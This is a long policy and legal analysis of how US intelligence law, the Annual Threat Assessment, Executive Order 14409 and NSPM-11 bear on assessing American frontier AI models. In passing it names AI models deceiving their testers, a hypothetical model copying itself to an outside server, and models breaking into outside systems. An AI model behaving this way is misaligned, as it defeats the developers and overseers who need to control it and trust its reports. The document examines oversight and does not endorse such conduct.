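Under an exception to the rule on physical surveillance, an agency may follow its own present and former contractors and their employees. A developer that sells its model to the CIA therefore exposes its staff to surveillance that the CIA could not conduct on the staff of a company that had never worked for it. The CIA would still need an authorized purpose. It would also need approval from a senior official or someone that official has designated, unless the surveillance was part of a security investigation, such as an inquiry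 into whether a contractor's employee can be trusted with secrets.

Section 2.5 covers any technique that would require a warrant in a criminal investigation, such as a wiretap or a search of private files. Before an agency may use one for intelligence purposes inside the country, or against a US person abroad, the Attorney General must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Even strong evidence that a model is dangerous does not meet this test, because it does not show that the company works for a foreign power.

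The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on intelligence surveillance and searches, applies alongside section 2.5. According to ODNI, the Attorney General authorized certain searches and surveillance of Americans overseas until 2008, when Congress began requiring an order from the FISA court. An American researcher therefore keeps this protection after moving to an employer's London office.

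An agency might instead try to place someone inside a developer. Section 2.9 forbids its people from joining an American organization without disclosing their affiliation to an appropriate official there, unless they follow approved procedures and secrecy is essential to a lawful purpose. At the CIA, secretly joining a private company would generally need the Director's approval and the General Counsel's agreement. Asking an employee for help without telling the company would need the Deputy Director's approval. Neither approval would let the CIA use its people to influence an ordinary American developer's decisions, for instance by pressing for a delayed release. The order allows secret influence only by the FBI in a lawful investigation, or over an organization that consists mainly of foreigners and that the agency reasonably believes acts for a foreign power.

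Agencies can't avoid these limits by having someone else collect the information. Section 2.12 forbids them to ask any person to do what the order prohibits, and the CIA applies its collection rules to its requests to foreign intelligence services. For example, the CIA could not ask a British service to collect information on an American lab in a way that the CIA's own rules forbid.

### How the procedures define the main terms

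Each agency applies these broad rules through its own procedures. The CIA's took effect in March 2017 and replaced rules first issued in 1987, according to Lawfare's *The CIA's New Guidelines Governing Publicly Available Information* (2017). The Homeland Security intelligence office issued its own in January 2017. Defense Department Manual 5240.01, from 2016, covers the NSA and the other defense agencies, though signals intelligence has additional rules. Progress elsewhere was slow. In September 2020, nearly four decades after Reagan signed the order, ODNI's *Status of Attorney General-Approved U.S. Person Procedures Under Executive Order 12333* (2020) was still tracking which agencies had completed theirs. Agencies can amend their procedures with the Attorney General's approval, so anyone deciding a real case should check for later versions.

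Under the CIA's rules, information is collected when the agency receives it for official purposes, even if the agency doesn't keep it. The Defense Department's manual takes the same approach. Searching data that the CIA already holds is not collection, and neither is receiving a report from another intelligence agency. The Department of Homeland Security distinguishes "access", which includes viewing information, from collection, which has to meet further conditions. ODNI similarly distinguishes collecting information from looking at what other federal agencies hold. It may also obtain most material from other intelligence agencies, apart from raw signals intelligence, before deciding whether the material can be kept. So once one agency has lawfully obtained the results of a model test, others can see them much more easily than if each had to collect them itself.

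The CIA's definition of public information includes anything published, accessible online to the public, or available by subscription or purchase, as long as the terms are generally available to the public. An analyst who pays for an ordinary subscription and questions a model is therefore gathering public information. Section 2.7 also lets agencies make contracts without revealing that they are the customer, if they do so for authorized intelligence purposes. If a developer builds a version without safeguards for the government, the results of testing it are not public, and the agency would need consent or another ground to collect them.

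The definition has no exception for leaks. If someone posts a developer's internal memo on an open website, the memo counts as public under the CIA's wording. Whether stolen model weights would also count is less clear, because other laws may restrict copying or using them. Under Section 2.8, the order does not authorize violating any statute.

The CIA and ODNI also may not collect information about US persons solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. For example, they may not build a file on a developer's public criticism of the government merely to keep track of the critic. The Department of Homeland Security forbids intelligence activities meant to suppress criticism or retaliate against whistleblowers.

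**Consent.** When an agency relies on consent, Section 2.3 requires that of "the person concerned". A developer can consent to the collection of information about itself and its model, but its users' conversations also concern the users. Their acceptance of the terms of service seems a weak basis for giving an intelligence agency millions of private conversations, and statutes on stored communications could independently forbid it. For the CIA, consent may be express or implied, and adequate published notice can be enough to imply it. Homeland Security's intelligence staff must consult the department's lawyers before relying on implied consent.

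Agencies have a limited time to decide whether they may keep information about Americans. The Homeland Security office has 180 days, which it can extend in 180-day steps up to five years. The Defense Department's manual ordinarily allows five years for information that an agency collected intentionally. The CIA must destroy unevaluated private communications within five years if it acquired them without the consent of anyone taking part. The same limit applies to unevaluated data that it expects to contain identifying information about Americans that is significant in amount or especially sensitive. The limit for other unevaluated material is 25 years, and both limits can be extended. The CIA may indefinitely keep information that it has evaluated and found to meet one of 22 criteria.

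These rules are hard to apply to model weights. A model may be able to reproduce personal details from its training data, but nobody can identify which weights concern which American. Feldman's objection that the law assumes traceable units of information applies to the model being tested as well as to the agency's own tools. The CIA's guidelines do not mention model weights. An agency could avoid much of the problem by testing the model on the developer's computers and keeping only the results.

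### How far the rules hinder an assessment

The third premise of the blind-spot argument, about approved procedures, is true, but the procedures vary widely by collection method. The CIA requires no supervisor's approval to collect public information or information the subject has agreed to provide. Interviewing third parties about a US person generally requires approval from a senior official or someone that official has designated. The CIA would have to ask the FBI or another federal agency to carry out a wiretap or search inside the country.

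Procurement review is easier still, because both the CIA's and ODNI's procedures largely exempt information needed for administrative purposes, including contracting. An agency considering buying a model can therefore ask about the supplier's finances, security and staff as part of the purchase. It could not use the purchase as a pretext for an intelligence inquiry, because ODNI's exemption does not cover information gathered directly for intelligence purposes.

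Both of these easy routes depend on the developer's cooperation, because the company decides what to publish and which models to lend. If it says nothing about an unreleased model that behaves badly, an agency has no public document to read and no consent to test the model. The remaining options are mostly secret, and without a foreign link the agency probably has neither the mission nor the legal grounds to use them. A supporter of the blind-spot argument could fairly claim that outside scrutiny would be most valuable in these cases.

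Defenders of the rules on US persons can reply that when a developer wants to hide a model the government needs to see, an intelligence agency is the wrong body to break into the company's secrets. Congress can instead give a regulator the power to demand access. On this view, the rules are working as intended and the gap is in civilian law.

Internal caution could also slow the work more than the formal limits do. Homeland Security's intelligence staff must consult the department's lawyers before starting any new or significantly revised initiative, and a first assessment of an American frontier model would probably count as one. This review would take time, but the lawyers would have little reason to stop a plan to read public reports, as long as the office could identify a mission for it.

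### Five examples

Suppose a developer discloses in a published safety report that its new model can find serious software flaws and sometimes deceives its testers. A CIA analyst may collect the report without a supervisor's approval because it is public. The analyst may keep the findings on software flaws because they help show what foreign hackers could do with the model. The findings on deception are harder to connect to the CIA's work, unless they affect how foreign users could exploit the model or whether the agency can rely on it. The Homeland Security office has more latitude because its guidelines list threats to critical infrastructure and significant threats to public health or safety among its departmental missions, without requiring a foreign link.

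**A model supplied under an agreement.** If a developer lends the NSA a model to test its hacking ability, the developer's consent covers information about the company and the product. The two sides should still write down what the NSA may do with the results. Under comparable rules, the CIA may share information it has properly kept with any federal agency that needs it for a lawful function, and a developer might not expect its test results to be shared so widely.

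The agreement should also cover conversation logs. If the developer shared its users' chats, its consent would not be enough, because the chats concern other people. The CIA would probably have to give such data special handling. According to the CIA's *Statement on the Release of the Central Intelligence Agency's Updated Executive Order*, staff who search particularly sensitive data for information about an American must, where practicable, record the purpose of the search. A test that uses only the agency's own prompts avoids these problems.

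An agency that suspects a developer of hiding evidence of misalignment might want to read an engineer's private messages. The CIA may not intercept them inside the United States. The FBI could seek legal authority for intelligence surveillance if it had probable cause to believe that the engineer was passing secrets to a foreign service. Suspicion that the company is hiding a dangerous model isn't enough, so the FBI would need evidence of a crime and would have to use ordinary criminal process.

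A foreign engineer on a temporary visa is not a US person, but FISA and the limits on surveillance inside the country still apply. If a colleague who had received the messages handed them over voluntarily, this would not be interception without consent, because one party to the conversation had agreed. The CIA distinguishes between information that someone volunteers, which can include an answer to a question, and information that an agency has tasked someone to get. The CIA could not ask the colleague to keep collecting messages and then treat them as volunteered.

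**An unsolicited whistleblower's letter.** Suppose the colleague writes to an agency unprompted and describes a model that copied itself to an outside server. The colleague can consent to the use of information about themselves, but not on behalf of the company or other employees. The Homeland Security office may still accept volunteered information that it could not have collected itself, provided it did not ask for the letter and the two sides do not expect a regular supply. It may then keep the letter while it decides whether the contents further one of its missions and qualify for permanent retention.

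ODNI may also receive information that people volunteer. If someone repeatedly sends identifying information about Americans that ODNI could not otherwise collect, the receiving office must consult ODNI's lawyers and civil-liberties staff. These rules are sensible, because otherwise an agency could turn a helpful employee into an informant without the approvals needed to recruit one.

The CIA would be in a more awkward position, because receiving the letter already counts as collection. If the letter contained evidence of a crime or of danger to someone's safety, the CIA's guidelines give it grounds to keep the letter and pass it to the FBI or another agency that needs it. The guidelines also allow the CIA to skip approvals when someone's life is in imminent danger and there is no time to get them. None of this would authorize a continuing CIA investigation of the developer.

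If a foreign hacking group pays for an American model and uses it to look for weaknesses in hospital networks, information about that use is foreign intelligence because the group is foreign. The rules on US persons protect the developer but not the group. An agency may still keep information about the developer where it forms part of the foreign intelligence, for example to explain which model the group used and how the model responded. The CIA may keep the company's name if its analysts need it to understand or act on the rest of the information.

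The rules still depend on how the agency collects the information and who the customer is. If the developer notices the account and reports it, the agency can use information about the company with the company's consent. If the agency wants to intercept the traffic at a data center in Virginia, FISA applies. If the foreign customer turns out to be an American living abroad, the agency must apply the US person rules to what it has gathered.

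## What the Annual Threat Assessment says about AI and what it leaves out

The Annual Threat Assessment is the best public evidence of what the intelligence community thinks it should warn about. In the 2026 edition, the agencies urged humans to keep control of AI, but named no AI developer or model and did not estimate how likely humans are to lose control. The agencies also said nothing about losing control of Chinese models, which they clearly may assess, so legal limits alone don't explain these omissions. Presidential priorities explain why subjects appear and disappear, but not why reports under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump avoided American developers.

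### What the law asks for

In 2020, Congress made the report an annual requirement, in what is now section 3043b of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Annual reports on worldwide threats*, requires the DNI to coordinate with the agency heads and submit a report assessing "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States" to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday in February.

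The section does not contain the word "foreign". Read literally, "worldwide threats" include a danger that begins in a Californian data center, because the United States is part of the world. A supporter of a narrower reading could reply that Congress asked for the intelligence community's assessment, and that each agency can contribute only what its missions allow. The yearly hearings were also customarily called "worldwide threats" hearings long before 2020, and they were mostly about foreign dangers.

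The literal reading seems better, at least for information that the government already holds. A statute that requires the Director to write an assessment presumably authorizes the analysis needed to write it, but it does not authorize any agency to gather new information about an American company.

The section also requires an unclassified report. The Director may add a classified annex, but only to protect intelligence sources and methods. A judgment based on a developer's published safety report would reveal neither, so the Director could not properly move it to the annex just because it was embarrassing. This makes an omission from the public report somewhat more informative, although the agencies also offer Congress separate classified briefings.

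### The reports from 2023 to 2025

In the 2023 report, the agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could shape norms, protect privacy and prevent dangerous outcomes. They did not blame any particular country, so the warning applied equally to American developers.

A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) repeated much of the warning under the heading "Disruptive Technology" but dropped the phrase about dangerous outcomes. The agencies added that AI could have "unintended consequences", such as deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. People would use AI to make most of these, so the agencies probably weren't referring to models acting on their own. The examples that followed were all foreign: Chinese surveillance companies, Chinese drug research and Russian deepfakes. Elsewhere, the agencies described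 the Chinese military's research on AI for missile guidance and predicted that governments would use generative AI to repress critics abroad.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) had no general technology section. The agencies sorted threats "by actor or perpetrator", and AI appeared only under China and Russia. They judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought China's military probably planned to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks. This layout left no obvious place for misaligned models, which have no perpetrator in the ordinary sense.

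| Report | Where AI appears | Actors named | Is a US-built model or loss of control a danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Technology section; China | None in the general warning; China elsewhere | Neither |
| 2024 | Technology section; China; Russia; repression abroad | None for "unintended consequences"; China and Russia elsewhere | Neither, though the general warning could cover US models |
| 2025 | China; Russia | China and Russia | Neither |
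| 2026 | Foreword; technology section; warfare; China | None for human control; China as a rival | Loss of control, in general terms; no US-built model |

### The 2026 report and testimony

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its latest assessment on March 18 and gave AI its own subsection, next to quantum computing. Most of the subsection is about competition. The agencies wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, but that other powers' progress is challenging this advantage. They called China the most capable competitor and cited its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They also explained why the United States and China both want to make advanced chips at home.

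Some passages come closer to addressing the hazards of American models. The agencies wrote in the introduction to the technology section that AI and quantum computing create new risks for "domestic and national security interests", and that these risks need serious analysis from the outset. They gave no example of a domestic risk. In the AI subsection, they wrote that it is essential for humans to "maintain control of the machines and how AI is used".

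The third passage follows a list of military and intelligence uses, such as choosing targets and searching large datasets. The agencies warned that these applications need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them broadly. The warning presumably covers American forces and intelligence agencies, which use AI in these ways. But it is about how governments use AI and does not address a commercial model escaping its developer.

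The Annual Threat Assessment does not provide an intelligence estimate of loss of control. It gives no probability, mechanism or time frame, though it includes numbers or likelihoods on other subjects. For example, the agencies project that the missiles threatening the United States will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they assess that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. The sentence about human control reads more like advice, which intelligence analysts normally leave to policymakers.

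In the Annual Threat Assessment, the agencies described the danger of quantum computing without naming an enemy. They explained that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which no country has yet built, could break the encryption that protects financial, medical and government data. That danger exists whoever builds the machine, and the agencies listed the United States among those investing billions in the field. They offered no similar account of how people might lose control of an AI system.

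The Annual Threat Assessment also covers misuse of AI only briefly. It notes in the AI subsection that AI could influence cyber operations and help design weapons, but the section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI. Neither does the passage on new biological threats, which lists bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and gene editing.

Gabbard (2026) went further in her testimony, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, telling the Senate Intelligence Committee that humans must remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The threat she described comes from the machines themselves, and she did not limit it to foreign ones. Her statement is the clearest acknowledgment of misalignment in the 2026 material, though she gave no example and named no developer.

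The prepared text, which ODNI (2026) submitted to the committee, linked the risks of AI more closely to China. One sentence began "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", which may be missing a "not", and went on to warn that widespread use of AI carries risks. Gabbard left out that opening clause and told senators that adoption at scale poses "serious risks", which made it a warning about AI in general. The omission may have been a deliberate change of emphasis or a repair to a confusing sentence.

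Gabbard described one real case of misuse, in which hackers used "an AI tool" in August 2025 to extort organizations in government, health care and emergency services, as well as religious institutions. The details match a case that Anthropic made public that month, in which a criminal used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organizations. If it is the same case, the only specific AI incident in the testimony involved an American model, though she named neither the model nor its maker. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called the operation "China-run", but Gabbard did not attribute it to a country in either version of her testimony.

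### How subjects reach the report

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director, prepares the report with the agencies. The report focuses on the most direct and serious threats, primarily over the next year, so it could leave out a hazard that analysts thought was grave but several years away.

The President's priorities also influence the assessment's contents. Gabbard told senators that it followed "the structure of priorities" in the President's National Security Strategy, beginning with threats to the homeland. The report cites the strategy and uses the same order, but does not explicitly say that it follows the strategy's priorities. The strategy, which the White House published in late 2025, treats AI mainly as a field in which American technology and standards should lead the world.

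The Director also maintains a more detailed ranking than the public report, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, under the President's guidance. Agencies use it to decide what to collect and how to divide analysts' time. A 2007 directive described the framework as a set of topics approved by the President and a matrix ranking countries and nonstate actors on each topic. The current rankings are secret, but a hazard not tied to a foreign country or group fits badly into such a matrix. Analysts with no assigned question about American models have little reason to write about them, even if there is no legal objection.

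A change of President can remove whole subjects from the Annual Threat Assessment. The 2024 assessment had separate sections on extreme weather and health, neither of which depends on an enemy. The agencies reported that weather related to El Niño could cost the world economy more than $3 trillion over the rest of the decade, and they predicted a shortage of at least 10 million health workers by 2030. The 2025 assessment, published after Trump took office, had neither section, although both reports cite the same statute. The law firm Steptoe, in *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025), called the new report narrower in scope and noted that it put transnational criminals first.

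The 2026 report also leaves out some foreign subjects. Defense One observed that the report and the Senate hearing had almost nothing on AI in election interference and disinformation, which intelligence leaders had discussed at length in 2024. The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) criticized ODNI's report for the same omission and for not mentioning Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure that ODNI had named a year earlier. All of these subjects are within the agencies' missions, so the law can't be the reason for leaving them out.

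Some critics may expect too much of a short public document. OODA Loop's opinion piece *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026) pointed out that critics call the report too vague or too cautious almost every year. Critics have also pushed for more attention to foreign threats. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), for example, complained that the agencies underestimate America's adversaries, especially in cyberspace and over Taiwan.

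### The 2021 assessment of domestic extremism

The agencies have written about a domestic threat before. In January 2021, soon after the attack on the Capitol, Biden asked the Director's office for a comprehensive assessment of domestic violent extremism, in coordination with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The office released an unclassified summary that March. The agencies judged that militia extremists and extremists motivated by race or ethnicity posed the most lethal threats. They also judged that lone attackers and small cells were more likely than organizations to carry out attacks.

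The authority for this work came from several sources. The FBI investigates domestic terrorism under its law-enforcement powers, and the Homeland Security intelligence office counts domestic terrorism among its missions. Congress made the Director's National Counterterrorism Center the government's main organization for analyzing terrorism but excluded intelligence that pertains exclusively to domestic terrorists. A separate provision lets the center receive, keep and share such intelligence. The Director could therefore combine the work of bodies that already had some authority over the subject, without anyone having to argue that the broad definition of national intelligence gave the CIA a new mission.

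The agencies cautioned in the summary itself that the Constitution may protect political advocacy and strong rhetoric. They also found that white supremacists had the most persistent foreign connections.

The Annual Threat Assessment of April 2021 also covered domestic extremists, including people motivated by domestic influences such as racial bias and hostility to the government. This counts against reading section 3043b as excluding domestic dangers. Later reports put more weight on foreign connections. The 2024 report described a "transnational" movement of racially motivated extremists. The 2026 report called lone offenders based in the United States the most likely source of a terrorist attack in the country, but described them as inspired by "foreign terrorist ideologies".

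This precedent only partly carries over to AI. The FBI had investigated domestic terrorism for decades, but no intelligence agency has a comparable responsibility for misaligned models. An assessment of American models would need to draw on Homeland Security for threats to infrastructure, the Energy Department for threats to the grid, and probably the Commerce Department's testers for technical evidence. A request from the President would also matter, because the FBI and Homeland Security already had their authority before January 2021, yet the Director's office produced the joint assessment only after Biden asked for it.

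### Why American developers are missing

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report discusses whether a Chinese model might escape its developer's control, though poor control at a Chinese laboratory would count as foreign intelligence on even the narrowest reading of the legal mandate. This suggests that the mandate is not the main reason the agencies are silent about the same problem in American models. The agencies do consider accidents in other fields, since the 2026 report warns about the unintentional release of pathogens.

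The law may still have an indirect effect. Analysts who have spent their careers on foreign targets may never propose an American one. A cautious drafter can also avoid a legal review by writing "AI" instead of "American AI".

Presidential priorities best explain the changes from year to year, such as the removal of the climate section and of AI disinformation, but they don't explain what stayed the same. AI safety was plainly a priority for the Biden administration. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The threat assessment that followed three months later still did not discuss any American developer as a source of danger.

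Lack of technical access could explain why the 2026 passages are so vague, especially about unreleased models. It doesn't explain the omission of public information well, because by March 2026 developers were publishing detailed safety reports and Anthropic itself had described the extortion case. But later events give the access explanation some support. In May, reports appeared that the NSA had been testing Anthropic's Mythos model, and in mid-2026 the Five Eyes partners publicly warned about the hacking abilities of frontier models. The agencies may have become more willing to speak once they had seen such a model themselves.

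The evidence that US intelligence agencies are reluctant to criticize American firms is mixed. They named Starlink, an American satellite service, when describing its value to Ukraine, so they do not avoid naming American products altogether. They did not name the extortion tool in their testimony, which fits the idea that they name American companies only when it is flattering. However, they also withheld the name of an American medical technology company hit by a cyberattack, and intelligence reports commonly omit the names of US persons. They named no Chinese AI developer either. The Defense Department had publicly labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk only weeks before the report came out, so the administration as a whole was willing to attack an American developer.

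The likeliest explanation is that the system for assigning work is built around foreign actors. That system reflects the agencies' legal history, but the law doesn't require it to exclude American models from analysis. Presidential priorities then determine which of the remaining subjects get space. This is an inference from public documents, and several kinds of evidence could overturn it:

- Drafts and lawyers' comments would be the most direct evidence. If analysts wrote about American models and lawyers removed the passage because of the agencies' mandate, the legal explanation would be much stronger. If political officials removed it, priorities or reluctance would be more likely.
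- The priorities framework would reveal whether anyone had asked analysts to study loss of control at all, and whether the question covered only foreign developers.
- A classified assessment that discussed American models in detail would count against both the legal and the access explanations, and would suggest that officials were being careful about what they said in public.
- If better access to models led to more specific warnings, while the law and the President's priorities stayed the same, lack of access would look like the main obstacle.

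The next assessment, due on February 1, 2027, will be a better test of the legal and priorities explanations than the last one, which used information available up to March 14, 2026, before the cases later that year in which American models broke into outside systems. If the next assessment discusses those cases and treats the models themselves as the danger, that would be hard to reconcile with a strict legal bar. If it discusses only foreign hackers' use of American models, both explanations would remain possible. Members of Congress don't have to wait for the next assessment, because FindLaw's version of the statute requires the Director to testify about the report in open session if the committees ask. They could ask whether anyone proposed a section on American models, and who decided against it.

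## Where intelligence agencies already test or oversee American models

The NSA tests American models for hacking ability, and an executive order lets its director decide which ones count as covered frontier models. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the President's AI task force. The blind-spot argument is therefore wrong if it means that intelligence agencies have no role in testing or overseeing American AI. But nearly all of this work concerns cybersecurity or the government's own use of AI. If a model deceives its developer without attacking any computer, no intelligence agency has a clear duty to find out, unless the agency plans to use the model.

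### The NSA's defensive mission

The NSA collects signals intelligence and also protects "national security systems". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes the legal definition of these as government computer systems that involve intelligence, codes, military command or weapons. The NSA's director is their "National Manager", a job that Executive Order 12333 lists separately from signals intelligence.

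This mission depends on what needs protecting, not on who threatens it. If an American model can find unknown flaws in a common operating system, every classified network that runs the system is at risk, whether the attacker is a foreign spy, an American criminal or the model acting on its own. The NSA has to know how good the model is at finding flaws before it can judge how urgently to fix the networks, and it needs no foreign link to justify testing the model. Such a test also raises few problems under the rules on US persons if the developer agrees and the NSA uses its own prompts.

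The defensive mission also covers models that the government installs on its own networks. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Testing a model on one of these networks is similar to checking a router, because both are part of a system the NSA has to protect.

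The NSA could often justify the same test on foreign intelligence grounds, because foreign hackers may use the model too. The defensive mission matters most when that justification is weak, for example when a model breaks into computers without anyone directing it.

This authority doesn't give the NSA the right to demand a model or spy on a developer, and it doesn't make the NSA responsible for the computers of hospitals or banks. It is also a poor basis for testing whether a model can help design a virus or manipulate its users, since neither ability has much to do with the security of a classified network.

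### The 2024 memorandum and the AI Security Center

In September 2023 the NSA announced an AI Security Center to bring together its work on protecting AI systems. The center received a formal role in testing models a year later, when Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, divided voluntary testing among several bodies and gave the center 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of offensive cyber capability. The tests were to measure how far a model could speed up cyberattacks "if misused", so they concerned what people might do with a model.

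The memorandum assigned the tests most relevant to misalignment to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), a civilian body. The institute's unclassified tests were to cover "system autonomy", including whether a model could carry out malicious behavior by itself.

Biden also ordered a review of the intelligence community's priorities, but only to improve how it identified foreign threats to the American AI industry, even though his administration worried openly about AI accidents. The only partial exception to this foreign focus was research. In the memorandum, Biden directed the NSA and the DNI's office, among others, to prioritize work on AI safety, which could include studying how models function internally. This instruction did not require them to assess a particular company's model.

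These assignments no longer apply. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but the memorandum formally remained in force until June 5, 2026, when National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) rescinded and replaced it, along with its associated guidance. The NSA was reportedly already testing Anthropic's Mythos in May, before Trump's June directives and while the old assignment still applied.

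The AI Security Center still exists, and NSPM-11 gives it new work with companies. The table compares the 2024 assignments with those in NSPM-11 and Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before NSPM-11.

| Task under the 2024 memorandum | Body | Position under the June 2026 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of offensive cyber capability | NSA | Replaced by a new benchmarking role |
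| Unclassified tests of cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks | AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | No equivalent assignment; voluntary testing may continue |
| Tests of nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | No equivalent assignment |
| Plan for classified tests of biological and chemical risks | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | No equivalent assignment |
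| Sharing test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days | All agencies that test models for safety | No equivalent duty |
| Yearly report to the President on test findings | AI Safety Institute | No equivalent duty |

The lack of an assignment does not make it illegal for an agency to test models. The Energy Department, for example, is still responsible by law for nuclear weapons and could test a model that a developer offered. But the June documents order a government-wide process for testing models before release for only one hazard, cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward AI security, such as protecting models from attack.

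### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 2 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computers. It gave the interagency Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritize the defense of national security systems, and included parallel instructions for the Pentagon's networks and civilian agencies. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA and others, where government and industry would look for software flaws and coordinate the fixes. Through the clearinghouse, the NSA's expertise can help protect software that ordinary companies use.

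Section 3 deals with the models themselves. It put three departments in charge: the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). Commerce has only a consulting role, an outcome that favored the NSA after the two sides' dispute in May over who should evaluate models. The departments had 60 days, until August 1, to create a process that works roughly as follows:

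1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests, for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director determines the score or other threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model under development qualifies.
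4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The second step is ambiguous. The order refers to determining "the threshold" for designation and then says the director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both and objects that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. "Both" is probably the right interpretation, since someone has to apply the threshold and the order names no one else.

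The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release, though news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. Ferren and Nguyen report in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that Trump nearly signed a version with a 90-day window in May, but withdrew it over fears that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China.

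Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. If the NSA's director finds that a model is extremely good at hacking, the developer can still release it the next day without breaking the order. But the clause limits only section 3, so it did not prevent the administration from using export controls against an Anthropic model that same month. It also does not bind Congress.

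Companies may find even a voluntary process hard to refuse. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that the government can use contracts, research funding and access to classified work as leverage, so participation could become a practical condition of doing business with the government. That pressure is strongest on large companies that want federal customers, while a developer that doesn't want them can ignore the framework.

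Ferren and Nguyen emphasize different weaknesses. Ferren expects the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules later, but thinks that other models will soon have the capabilities under review. Nguyen worries more about the threshold for review. A model that looks ordinary in an isolated test can become a powerful hacking tool when connected to other software, so its score depends partly on what the testers build around it. Dangerous models will go unreviewed if the threshold is too high, but the few qualified testers won't be able to keep up if it is too low.

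Under Nguyen's proposal, leading performance in autonomous operations and scientific reasoning would also trigger a review, not just leading performance in cyber operations. That would bring the designation closer to covering misalignment. But the order mentions only cyber capabilities, so an NSA director who used the benchmark to measure a model's honesty for its own sake would be going beyond the order.

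### What was in place after the August deadline

On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials also would not say who had seen it.

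According to Campus Technology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They reportedly persuaded the White House not to interfere with the comparison tests that developers run while building a model. The framework reportedly covers only proprietary models and excludes open ones, which anyone can download. That is a strange gap for a security program, because a developer cannot recall an open model after release.

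Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask who would classify models as national security risks, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. By September 3 the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the lawsuit and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. A week later the framework was still not public, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

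Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a detailed list of hacking tests would help attackers choose their tools. The procedures seem to need less protection, because outsiders could learn how a developer appeals, or whether the NSA's director has designated any model, without learning how to break into anything.

Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that by October a voluntary process run within the Commerce Department had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The order gives the NSA the power to designate, but Commerce, a civilian department, ran the reviews that reporters could describe. Commerce may be dealing with the companies while the NSA supplies the classified tests, or the reviews may rest on Commerce's own agreements with developers. The public evidence doesn't settle which, and the NSA's authority on paper doesn't prove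 how much testing it does under the framework.

The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relied on existing budgets and did not make clear what resources would be available for benchmarking. It also warned that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in one place would create an attractive target for hackers.

### What NSPM-11 requires of models the agencies adopt

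NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. But it also sets conditions for the models that agencies adopt, and these come closer to misalignment than anything in Executive Order 14409. All such models must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which the White House memorandum defines:

- *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
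- *Robustness* is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended use.
- *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives.
- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary.

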